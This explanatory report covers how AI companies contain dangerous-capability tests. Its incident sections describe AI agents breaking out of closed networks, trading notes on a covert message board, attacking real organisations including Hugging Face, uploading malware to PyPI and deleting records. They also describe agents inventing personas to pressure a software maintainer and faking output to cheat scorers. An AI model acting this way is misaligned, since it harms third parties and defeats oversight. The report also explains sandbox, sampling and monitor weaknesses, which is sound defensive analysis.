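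A company can give evaluators access to a model without handing over the weights. Under *structured access*, the model stays on the company's computers and the evaluator works through an interface that permits only certain operations. The evaluator might request particular internal measurements and receive only those. For a further-training experiment, the evaluator could send the training data and then question a temporary copy that the company's system has trained on it. The company can also give each evaluator an account that expires on an agreed date and keep especially sensitive documents in a reading room on its premises.

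Some newer tools protect the evaluator's secrets as well. A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a computer where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing inside. An evaluator could put its test questions there, the company could supply the model, and both would receive only the scores. That would prevent a company from training on the questions. But the parties still have to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues think these tools need to become more efficient before companies can depend on them for very large models.

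When evaluators use the model through an interface, the company can record each request and cut off access at once, and the weights can't be stolen from the evaluator's office. An evaluator can still misuse the answers. Evaluators who test a model's hacking ability also need a safe place to run the agent, and Anthropic now has separate rules for partners' test environments.

### When access ends and what the log records

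People often keep their access after they change teams or finish a contract, because nobody remembers to remove their permissions. The simplest remedy is to make every permission expire unless someone renews it. In the invented trial, each participant's account could stop working when they hand in their plan, and all other access would end when the approval expires after eight weeks. The Select Agent Program's three-year approvals suit laboratories that do the same work for decades, but would be far too long for a model the company may replace in months.

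A useful log for a helpful-only model would record who used it, on which device and under which approval, the model version and settings, and the full text of each exchange. Anthropic's missing filters would not have shown up in a log without the settings, and Anthropic couldn't have searched the conversations afterwards without the text.

According to rud.is, another incident in the August report involved an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a log.

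Recording everything is much easier than reading it, so companies usually check only a sample. During the period covered by the August report, Anthropic's main monitor read 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If someone made ten harmful requests, a 25% sample would have a 94% chance of including at least one, while a 0.2% sample would have a 2% chance. Even with 100 harmful requests, the chance with a 0.2% sample would be only 18%. The monitor could also fail to recognise a sampled request as harmful.

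Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents whose protections are too weak. Sampling makes little sense for a helpful-only model with a few dozen users, because an automated monitor can check every exchange and a person can review whatever it flags.

Someone other than the users should hold the logs. A test team that can edit its own records can hide a mistake, and an agent with the same permissions might do so too. The logs also need strong protection, because the transcripts of a weapons test contain the answers the company is trying to keep from spreading, and a thief could read them there without having the model.

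It is hard to say how long to keep these records. Thirty days may be reasonable for customers, some of whom have been promised that Anthropic will keep nothing, but that period would have been useless for the platform gap, which nobody found for eleven months. The Select Agent Program's three years is a better guide for the basic record of who used a helpful-only model and when. A company could delete the most dangerous transcripts sooner, after a reviewer had checked them, and keep the scores and access records.

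### Protecting the stored weights

All of these controls work only while the model stays on the company's systems. Anyone who steals a helpful-only copy can run it without an account, monitoring or a time limit.

According to rud.is, Anthropic describes ten measures against theft of its model weights. Two people must approve access to the weights, so a dishonest employee can't act alone. Staff log in with physical security keys from approved devices, and those with the most powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Only approved programs can run on protected machines. Anthropic also divides its network into sections and limits where in the cloud its staff can store data.

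A company can also limit how fast data leaves its network, which works because weights files are very large. A thief could copy a two-terabyte file in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit doesn't stop someone who can walk out with a disk, and it works less well if the thief can send pieces by many routes at once.

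The measures have weaknesses that outsiders can't fully judge. Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten and didn't reveal which six. A second approver adds little if that person approves every request without reviewing it. New data centres, some less secure than others, also give attackers more places to try.

Anthropic designed its current protections, part of its ASL-3 standard, to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. The company says no frontier developer can stop those today. thezvi considers this level of protection unacceptable for a model as capable as Anthropic's internal Model 2. A company that knows it can't keep a state out should store as little as possible that a state would want.

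Better safeguards on public models may make theft of the weights more likely, because they close off other ways of getting unrestricted answers. A helpful-only copy is an especially attractive target, so it should be protected at least as well as the company's best ordinary model, including during tests. Testers often want a copy on a research machine, where it loads quickly and they don't need a second person's permission to use it. If the tests need only questions and answers, the company can instead keep the file in its most secure system and give the testers an interface, as it would for an outside evaluator.

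## What went wrong in the cyber tests of 2026

Vetting users and guarding weights do little to stop a model from causing damage itself during a test. Between January and July 2026, AI models taking hacking tests attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment. Anthropic's used an internet connection that a testing partner had left open by mistake, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the models in its tests internet access.

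### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It began with a test on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a given weakness in a program into a working attack. The model proves it succeeded by submitting a secret piece of text, called a flag, that the attack uncovers. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had "reduced cyber refusals" and ran without the classifiers that normally stop high-risk hacking. The models had no direct internet connection and could install software only through an internal server that kept copies of public programs.

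Two models took part in the attack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. Each agent was a separate run of a model in its own sandbox, with no approved way to contact the others.

Warning signs appeared well before July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the software server in May, and some reached the internet. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call team still advised that the run didn't need to stop.

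The agents kept using the server until July 4, when their traffic disabled it. Staff then discovered the takeover, closed the routes they knew about and restarted hacking tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the later attack, which came from new runs and a different flaw. But it would have given staff an extra week to find the takeover, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

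From July 8, agents reached the internet through another previously unknown flaw. By July 11, they had used leaked passwords and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own commands on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories along with passwords and some private data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

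Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on July 16, before either company knew its source. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, six days after the break-in had ended, and was about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Investigators looking into that attack connected OpenAI to the break-in the next day, when they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on an outside service.

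Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, studied the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were running the research model. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined it, although many had written in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

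### Open connections at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. All three happened in test environments run by Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a flag. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

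In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, so it attacked the real company. It took passwords and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's fuller September assessment says the model also deleted records, which the July report had not mentioned.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python code. The software stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed it. One of these belonged to a security company that scans new software for malware. Mythos 5 obtained passwords from that system and used them to get into the company's database.

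In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped later in the run, after concluding that the company was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the attacks. Anthropic had also missed an incident from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Staff found this fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR. The first search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

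Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. There are therefore unlikely to be many undiscovered attacks, although the review depended on Claude's judgement of what other Claude models had done.

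Irregular also ran tests for other companies. In August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. The News identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and repeats a report that it altered another company's internal systems. Irregular said this was the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. The harm is hard to assess because Meta hasn't named the company, identified the systems or disclosed whether any data was exposed (eSecurity Planet, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*).

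An OpenAI model in one of Irregular's tests also attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name, according to OpenAI (2026). Google's case became public in September. The blogger Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of these incidents, quotes a report that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. Google said the model stopped each time it determined that the target was real. Models from four developers had attacked outsiders from one supplier's environments, and none of those developers could have found the fault by inspecting only its own network.

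### The UK institute's deliberately open network

AISI's incident took place between July 25 and 28. The institute was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for agents to attack, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would.

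In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not sanctioned. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, so these figures may exaggerate how much more prone Mythos 5 is to such behaviour. One Mythos 5 agent had left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of that agent's single line of attack.

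An agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, and it sent messages and files directly to real people. The maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

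AISI found no real-world harm from the attempt. But according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, a suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented something worse.

On July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. That was much faster than OpenAI's response, but nobody had been watching the test itself, and the agents had been active for up to three days.

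### Which safeguards were missing

| Incident | Safeguards that were off | How the models got online | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Misuse classifiers, the usual product instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Break-out from a closed network | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic at Irregular | Misuse classifiers and the usual monitoring | A partner's error | Anthropic, in a later search |
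| AISI | Misuse classifiers | By design | AISI's general security monitoring |

In the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, its models had their normal safety training and lacked only the outer protections, so they were classifiers-off configurations, not helpful-only models. Wijk and colleagues found that neither of OpenAI's models was helpful-only either. It is less clear whether OpenAI had also reduced their refusals in some other way, because "reduced cyber refusals" could refer to a change in the models or just to the missing classifiers.

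The incidents are therefore only indirect evidence of what a helpful-only model would do in the same tests. It might do worse. Two of the Claude models eventually wrote that their targets were real, and one of them stopped, which a model without harmlessness training might be less likely to do. But the study of helpful-only models found that they generally followed instructions, except those to refuse harmful requests, so a clear rule about which systems to leave alone might work just as well on them. None of these reports compares the two kinds of model.

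The incidents are strong evidence that any capable agent needs close containment during a hacking test, whichever model variant it runs on. They are much weaker evidence against keeping a helpful-only model for biology tests, partly because a model that answers biologists' questions in a chat window has no tools for attacking a computer.

### Why the models attacked real systems

An open network made the attacks possible at Irregular and AISI, and Anthropic is probably right that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But open networks can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's network was supposed to be closed and its agents still got out. Most agents with internet access also stayed within bounds, including those in 112 of AISI's 122 runs. The AISI figure isn't comparable with the six harmful runs among 141,006 in Anthropic's first search, because most of Anthropic's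 test environments have no internet connection.

Blocked or impossible tasks appear in all three sets of incidents. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

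The true number of impossible tasks may be higher. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the intended weakness, which would be at least 269 tasks. If so, models got credit for at least about 70 tasks that they must have solved another way.

AISI had a similar problem. Mistakes in some of its prompts led agents to wrongly conclude that they couldn't solve the task within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the information they needed. Impossible tasks seem to be a common trigger for misbehavior, but not a necessary one. Testers can't remove them all, because a test of a model's maximum ability needs problems at the edge of what it can do, and nobody knows in advance which of those it can solve. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message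 board, and it had let some work far longer than customers can.

Unclear instructions explain more of what went wrong at Irregular than at OpenAI. Anthropic's prompts never specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack, and they wrongly stated that everything it could reach was simulated. AISI's prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, but it didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. OpenAI clearly instructed its agents to use only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this instruction at length while looking for ways around it.

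Anthropic tested how much a clearer instruction would have helped. It replayed the Mythos 5 run from points just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and never without one. The original run lasted 1,881 actions, so a rule given at the beginning could have lost much of its effect long before the end. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the reminder came after Mythos 5 had already started down a harmful path, and a rule given at the beginning might have prevented that.

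OpenAI's training probably made its models more likely to cheat. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing how it behaved. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward for a perfect answer. OpenAI's review found that such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the research model, as did attempts to probe the surrounding systems. Agents also shared more serious information through unapproved channels. The research model had trained during the weeks when the first message boards existed. These findings closely fit the behaviour in July, but OpenAI hasn't reported training a comparable model without rewards for cheating, so we can't tell how much difference they made.

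The early signs at OpenAI also came from ordinary work. The agent that first tried to get past the network controls in May was filling in a spreadsheet and couldn't open its linked files. Willison's list includes OpenAI agents that exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis during web research tasks. Hacking tests are riskier because they require the model to attack something, but models also look for ways around obstacles in other tasks.

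### Would the usual protections have stopped the attacks?

Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI reports that its misuse safeguards would have flagged the models' ExploitGym output as unsafe. But testers can't leave these filters on during a hacking test, because they would also block the attacks the test is meant to measure.

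Other protections look more useful during a test. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's products instead of the sparse instructions used for research models. That comparison did not involve the classifiers. A separate system that uses a second model to review risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

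A 100-fold reduction is very large, but OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. If it had applied evenly to the 700 that joined the attack, seven would have remained. They would have had much less help from one another, and some might never have found the message board. But according to Wijk and colleagues, a single agent found both the first working Hugging Face passwords and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Better instructions would have made the attack much less likely but not impossible. OpenAI also doesn't report whether the same instructions lower a model's score on the tasks it is supposed to attempt, which a tester would need to know before adopting them.

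Anthropic checked its monitors against the same incidents. New monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Judging a model's actions has an advantage here over relying on its explanation. Both companies have since tightened their monitoring and isolation of tests.

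### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools.) Claude had wrong information about its situation and, in Anthropic's view, did roughly what the exercise required. Anthropic based that judgement largely on Claude's written reasoning, in which it regularly called the internet a simulation.

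By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its new assessment identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue with its task. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5.

In one experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the copies hadn't seen the false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original model some reason to think it was in a simulation.

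The results of a second experiment are harder to attribute to a mistaken belief that the internet was not real. Anthropic went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the malicious software, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with the upload in about 45% of replays, the same rate as before. If the mistaken belief had been the main cause, weakening it should have made uploads less frequent. Only an unambiguous statement that the model was connected to a live system on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by that route.

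The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth had different faults. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays with hints that the attack was unauthorised. Anthropic had praised the internal research model in July for stopping, but the model carried on in most replays, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

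Anthropic's replays are limited because they start in the middle of runs that had already gone wrong, other models graded most of the results, and simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce the real internet. The replays still support the September view better than the July one. The open connection explains how Claude reached real companies, but not why three models continued after seeing signs that the companies were real.

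Newer models did much better in a simulation of a similar exercise, which could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even 30% is far too high for a company to rely on a model's own restraint during a test.

### What independent investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They took no payment. OpenAI had first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce any flag. The agents mainly wanted information about the automatic scorer, which they expected to reject flags obtained by cheating.

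The difference matters to test designers because hiding the answers wouldn't have removed this motive. Some agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained output that agents had faked. The examples that the investigators found were small and obvious trials, meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But a company that uses a test to decide whether a model is dangerous needs to know that the model got its score by doing the task.

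The investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't question the research model. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they acknowledge that it made mistakes and could have misled them. Their account of what the agents did is probably sound in outline, since they could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

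METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that, for safety reviews, METR researchers were getting the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's staff. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident.

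METR also runs agent tests, so it had to check them too. On August 31, it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). This result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because Anthropic's first search missed an incident from six months earlier.

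## Containing a test run

After the attacks of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all changed how they contain hacking tests. Their new rules overlap a great deal, and most of the steps below come from them. Anthropic asks its testing partners to commit to its rules, but no regulator enforces any of the three sets. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, though shared practice could later inform formal standards.

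### Choosing the variant and the tools

Testers should choose the least capable variant and the fewest tools that will answer their question, because a weaker model with fewer tools can do less damage if every other precaution fails. To find out whether a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, they may need a helpful-only model, but they don't need to give it a web browser or let it run code. A test of whether a model can break into a server does need those tools, but an ordinary model with its classifiers off may be enough. Testers can usually find out whether it is by counting its refusals on a few sample tasks.

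Anthropic's rules for partners apply to a model that already has reduced cyber safeguards and don't address whether the test needs that model. *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 by Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, gives more help with tools. It covers tests with reduced safeguards and recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and network connection. It also recommends limiting permissions and using passwords and keys that expire quickly.

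Testers should also limit how long runs last. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the improvised message board the longer they worked, so a cautious tester would start with short runs and allow longer ones only for tasks where the short runs are inconclusive.

### Isolating the network

Anthropic wants every hacking test to run by default in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model, which runs elsewhere, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take them.

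OpenAI's agents got online in July through a shared software server, so OpenAI now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet indirectly as well as directly. The one exception is a service that supplies stored copies of web material to tests that need it. Each high-risk test must also run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the agent's programs from the physical machine. The sandbox and the wider computing cluster each have their own network controls, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop anything inside from changing its own network limits.

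During the July response, OpenAI removed the software server from this research environment. That is the safest solution where practical, and it is often practical because testers can install the programs an agent will need before the run begins.

Test runs also need isolation from one another. OpenAI had given many runs the same login for the software server, so an agent in one run could leave notes that agents in the others could read. Anthropic's rules for partners don't cover communication between runs. A sandbox that connects only to the model should prevent most of this communication, but agents with internet access can use public websites, as one did at AISI. Giving each run its own login and storage, and deleting both afterwards, would remove the easiest channels.

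### Checking that the isolation works

Irregular's environments were supposed to be closed off from the internet, but they had an open connection that nobody noticed. Even a crude check, such as trying to open a web page from inside the sandbox, would probably have revealed it. Anthropic now requires partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation.

Anthropic also wants partners to have the model under test check its own sandbox. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the internet stays off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. These precautions are necessary because the check is itself a hacking test and the sandbox may fail.

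A sandbox may be insecure even after a series of failed escapes. If a model tries 300 times and never gets out, its true success rate could still be as high as one in 100, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a test with 10,000 runs could produce 100 escapes. Anthropic therefore recommends testing the sandbox at length before an evaluation that will involve hundreds or thousands of runs.

OpenAI plans to test its research environments regularly with its own models, and eventually to have agents attack the environments continuously. This would catch faults that appear when someone changes a setting between evaluations. AISI wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get. Its August lessons don't include an escape attempt by the model. The two approaches work well together because the limits still apply if an escape attempt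 misses a weakness.

Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach anything outside it. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

Testers also need to check the names of fictional targets. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks whether an invented company name matches a real business or website, but in this case it missed a little-known web address. It now thinks testers should repeat the check before each run, because people register new addresses all the time. Testers could avoid the problem by using addresses that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. However, a model might recognise the ending and conclude that its actions have no real consequences.

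These checks take time, which outside evaluators often lack. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to test a new model and usually runs thousands of simulations. It could check names and network settings before the model arrives and rehearse the escape test with an older model. Only the final attempt would then have to fit into those two or three days.

### Confirming that the task can be solved

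Impossible tasks often triggered the attacks, and all three organisations identified them as a problem but have responded differently. Anthropic requires partners to confirm that each task is solvable in principle. AISI is adding checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route, which is stricter because a task might be solvable only by cheating. OpenAI's plan contains no such check for evaluations, although unsolved tasks dominated its agents' message board. It relies more on containment and on training models to behave better when they get stuck.

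The most convincing check is a worked solution, in which the person who wrote the task runs a program that completes it inside the finished environment. This shows that the target is working and the intended route is open. It doesn't make the test easier, because the task can still be too hard for every current model. However, requiring a worked solution rules out tasks made from real software flaws that nobody has yet exploited, which may reveal the most about a very capable model. For those tasks, testers would have to rely on tighter containment.

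A solvable task can also become impossible during a run. In two of the incidents at Irregular, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target and looked for another. An automatic check could test every few minutes whether the target still responds, and end the run if it doesn't. The agent also needs a working way to give up, which the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 lacked in January.

### Stating the scope as instructions

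Anthropic wants every prompt to list the targets, the actions the model may take and the limits of the network. It also wants testers to phrase those limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas the claim becomes false and could lead the model to treat any website it reaches as simulated.

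The prompt needs to rule out other targets as well as name the permitted one. Irregular's instructions gave the fictional company's name and the internal addresses where the model would find it, but in a handful of runs, models targeted the real company anyway. A model that can't get into the listed addresses may not treat other systems as off limits unless the prompt excludes them.

AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools. It writes that the need for such instructions hadn't previously been clear with models that had alignment training. Testers can no longer assume that models don't need these instructions, but they can't rely on a prompt to contain a model either. The Australian guidance cautions against depending on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder lost much of its effect within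 three turns, so it would also make sense to repeat the main limits throughout a long run.

### Watching the run live

All three organisations now want to monitor tests as they happen. They differ over whether software or a person should stop a run.

Anthropic requires partners to continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor can be another model or a set of fixed rules, but it must be configured with the scope of the exercise. If the tested model goes outside that scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. For its internal tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they take effect. AISI has also introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run.

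At OpenAI, people make more of these decisions. The company aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, on-call staff can end the experiment at once or spend up to 30 more minutes checking whether the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

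A delay of up to an hour may be acceptable when the agent is still inside a closed network and has several barriers left to cross. It is too long when the agent has internet access, because the malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded did its damage within about an hour. A test with internet access therefore needs a monitor that can act without waiting for a person.

Legitimate hacking tests can trigger automatic stops, because they consist largely of behaviour that would look alarming anywhere else. According to Irregular, existing tools flag most of the attacks a model is supposed to carry out. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms, compared with six runs that did real harm. Losing 1% of the runs would hardly affect the results, but reviewing the alarms at half an hour each would take 700 hours. People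 with that many alerts to review start dismissing them, so the monitor needs a precise description of what each test permits.

### Naming the person who must stop it

OpenAI's on-call staff had traced the alert to the June run and let it continue, so more monitoring would not have stopped it. OpenAI is now writing down which kinds of behaviour require escalation, who may pause a test or isolate a system, and who may approve a restart. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers a page.

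One named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should have a duty to stop the test, because someone who only has permission may wait for a more senior person to decide. The trigger should be something they can observe, such as any contact with a system not on the permitted list, so that they don't have to judge the model's intentions.

Shutting everything down can be difficult. OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs on July 19, within hours of the alert. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found another copy still running. AISI stopped its runs and also disabled internal access to its most capable models. The Australian guidance recommends practising an emergency shutdown, which would show a company in advance whether it can find every copy.

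When an outside evaluator runs the test, both sides should be able to stop it. If the sandbox connects only to the model, the developer can end every run by cancelling the evaluator's key, without having to reach the evaluator first. Somebody must also know what the two sides have agreed, since Anthropic's incidents began with a misunderstanding about whether Irregular's environment was closed. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup with its customers. According to CTech, OpenAI is reviewing how it handles internet access, monitoring and stopping procedures in outside tests.

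### Biosafety levels

The steps above would be excessive for a multiple-choice test. Biologists similarly match a laboratory's precautions to the hazard. American laboratories use four *biosafety levels*, which the CDC and NIH describe in a joint manual. Each level adds precautions to the one below.

| Level | Typical agents | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as baker's yeast | Open benches, handwashing, basic protective clothing |
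| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate danger, such as salmonella | Restricted entry, and safety cabinets for work that could create a spray or mist |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of doors, air that flows inwards, and cabinets for all open work with the agent |
| BSL-4 | Agents that are often fatal and usually have no vaccine or treatment, such as the Ebola virus | An isolated zone, with full-body suits that have their own air supply or with completely sealed cabinets |

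The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American laboratories could run routine diagnostic tests on patient samples at BSL-2, but had to use BSL-3 to grow the virus, because growing it produces much larger quantities.

A company that followed this example would assign a containment level to each combination of model, tools and network, rather than one permanent level to a helpful-only model. The same model might need little containment while answering a list of questions, and much more once it can run code. If the company added a tool halfway through a project, it would have to reassess the level, just as a laboratory must when it moves from testing samples to growing a virus.

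A BSL-3 laboratory must verify before it opens, and at least once a year afterward, that its airflow and other systems work. That interval suits walls and fans because they change slowly. But someone can change a computer network in seconds without anyone else noticing, so Anthropic's requirement to check before every evaluation is reasonable.

The comparison with a biological laboratory is less useful for tests in which the model's answers are the danger. A laboratory worker who goes home uninfected takes nothing dangerous along, but a participant in an uplift trial can remember what a helpful-only model wrote. No sandbox prevents this, so the company has to rely on vetting participants and limiting what they ask.

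### Four tiers of test

The following tiers are a synthesis of the rules and incidents described so far. No company or government has adopted them.

| Tier and test | Variant | Tools and network | Monitoring | Who or what stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question-and-answer test | Helpful-only if refusals would spoil the result | No tools; answers go to a protected log | Checks of the log during the run | The tester |
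| 2. Human uplift trial | Helpful-only, and only for tasks that need it | A chat window; any web search goes through a separate, logged service | Automated check of every exchange, with a person reviewing what it flags | An engineer on call, who can end anyone's access |
| 3. Offline hacking test | Classifiers-off, unless its refusals would spoil the result | Hacking tools in a sandbox, with no direct or indirect route out | Live monitor of reasoning, actions and network traffic | The monitor ends the run; a named person decides whether to end the test |
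| 4. Hacking test with internet access | Classifiers-off, with its safety training intact | Only the addresses the test needs | Monitor checks each action before it takes effect, and a person watches throughout | The monitor, the person watching or the developer, each acting alone |

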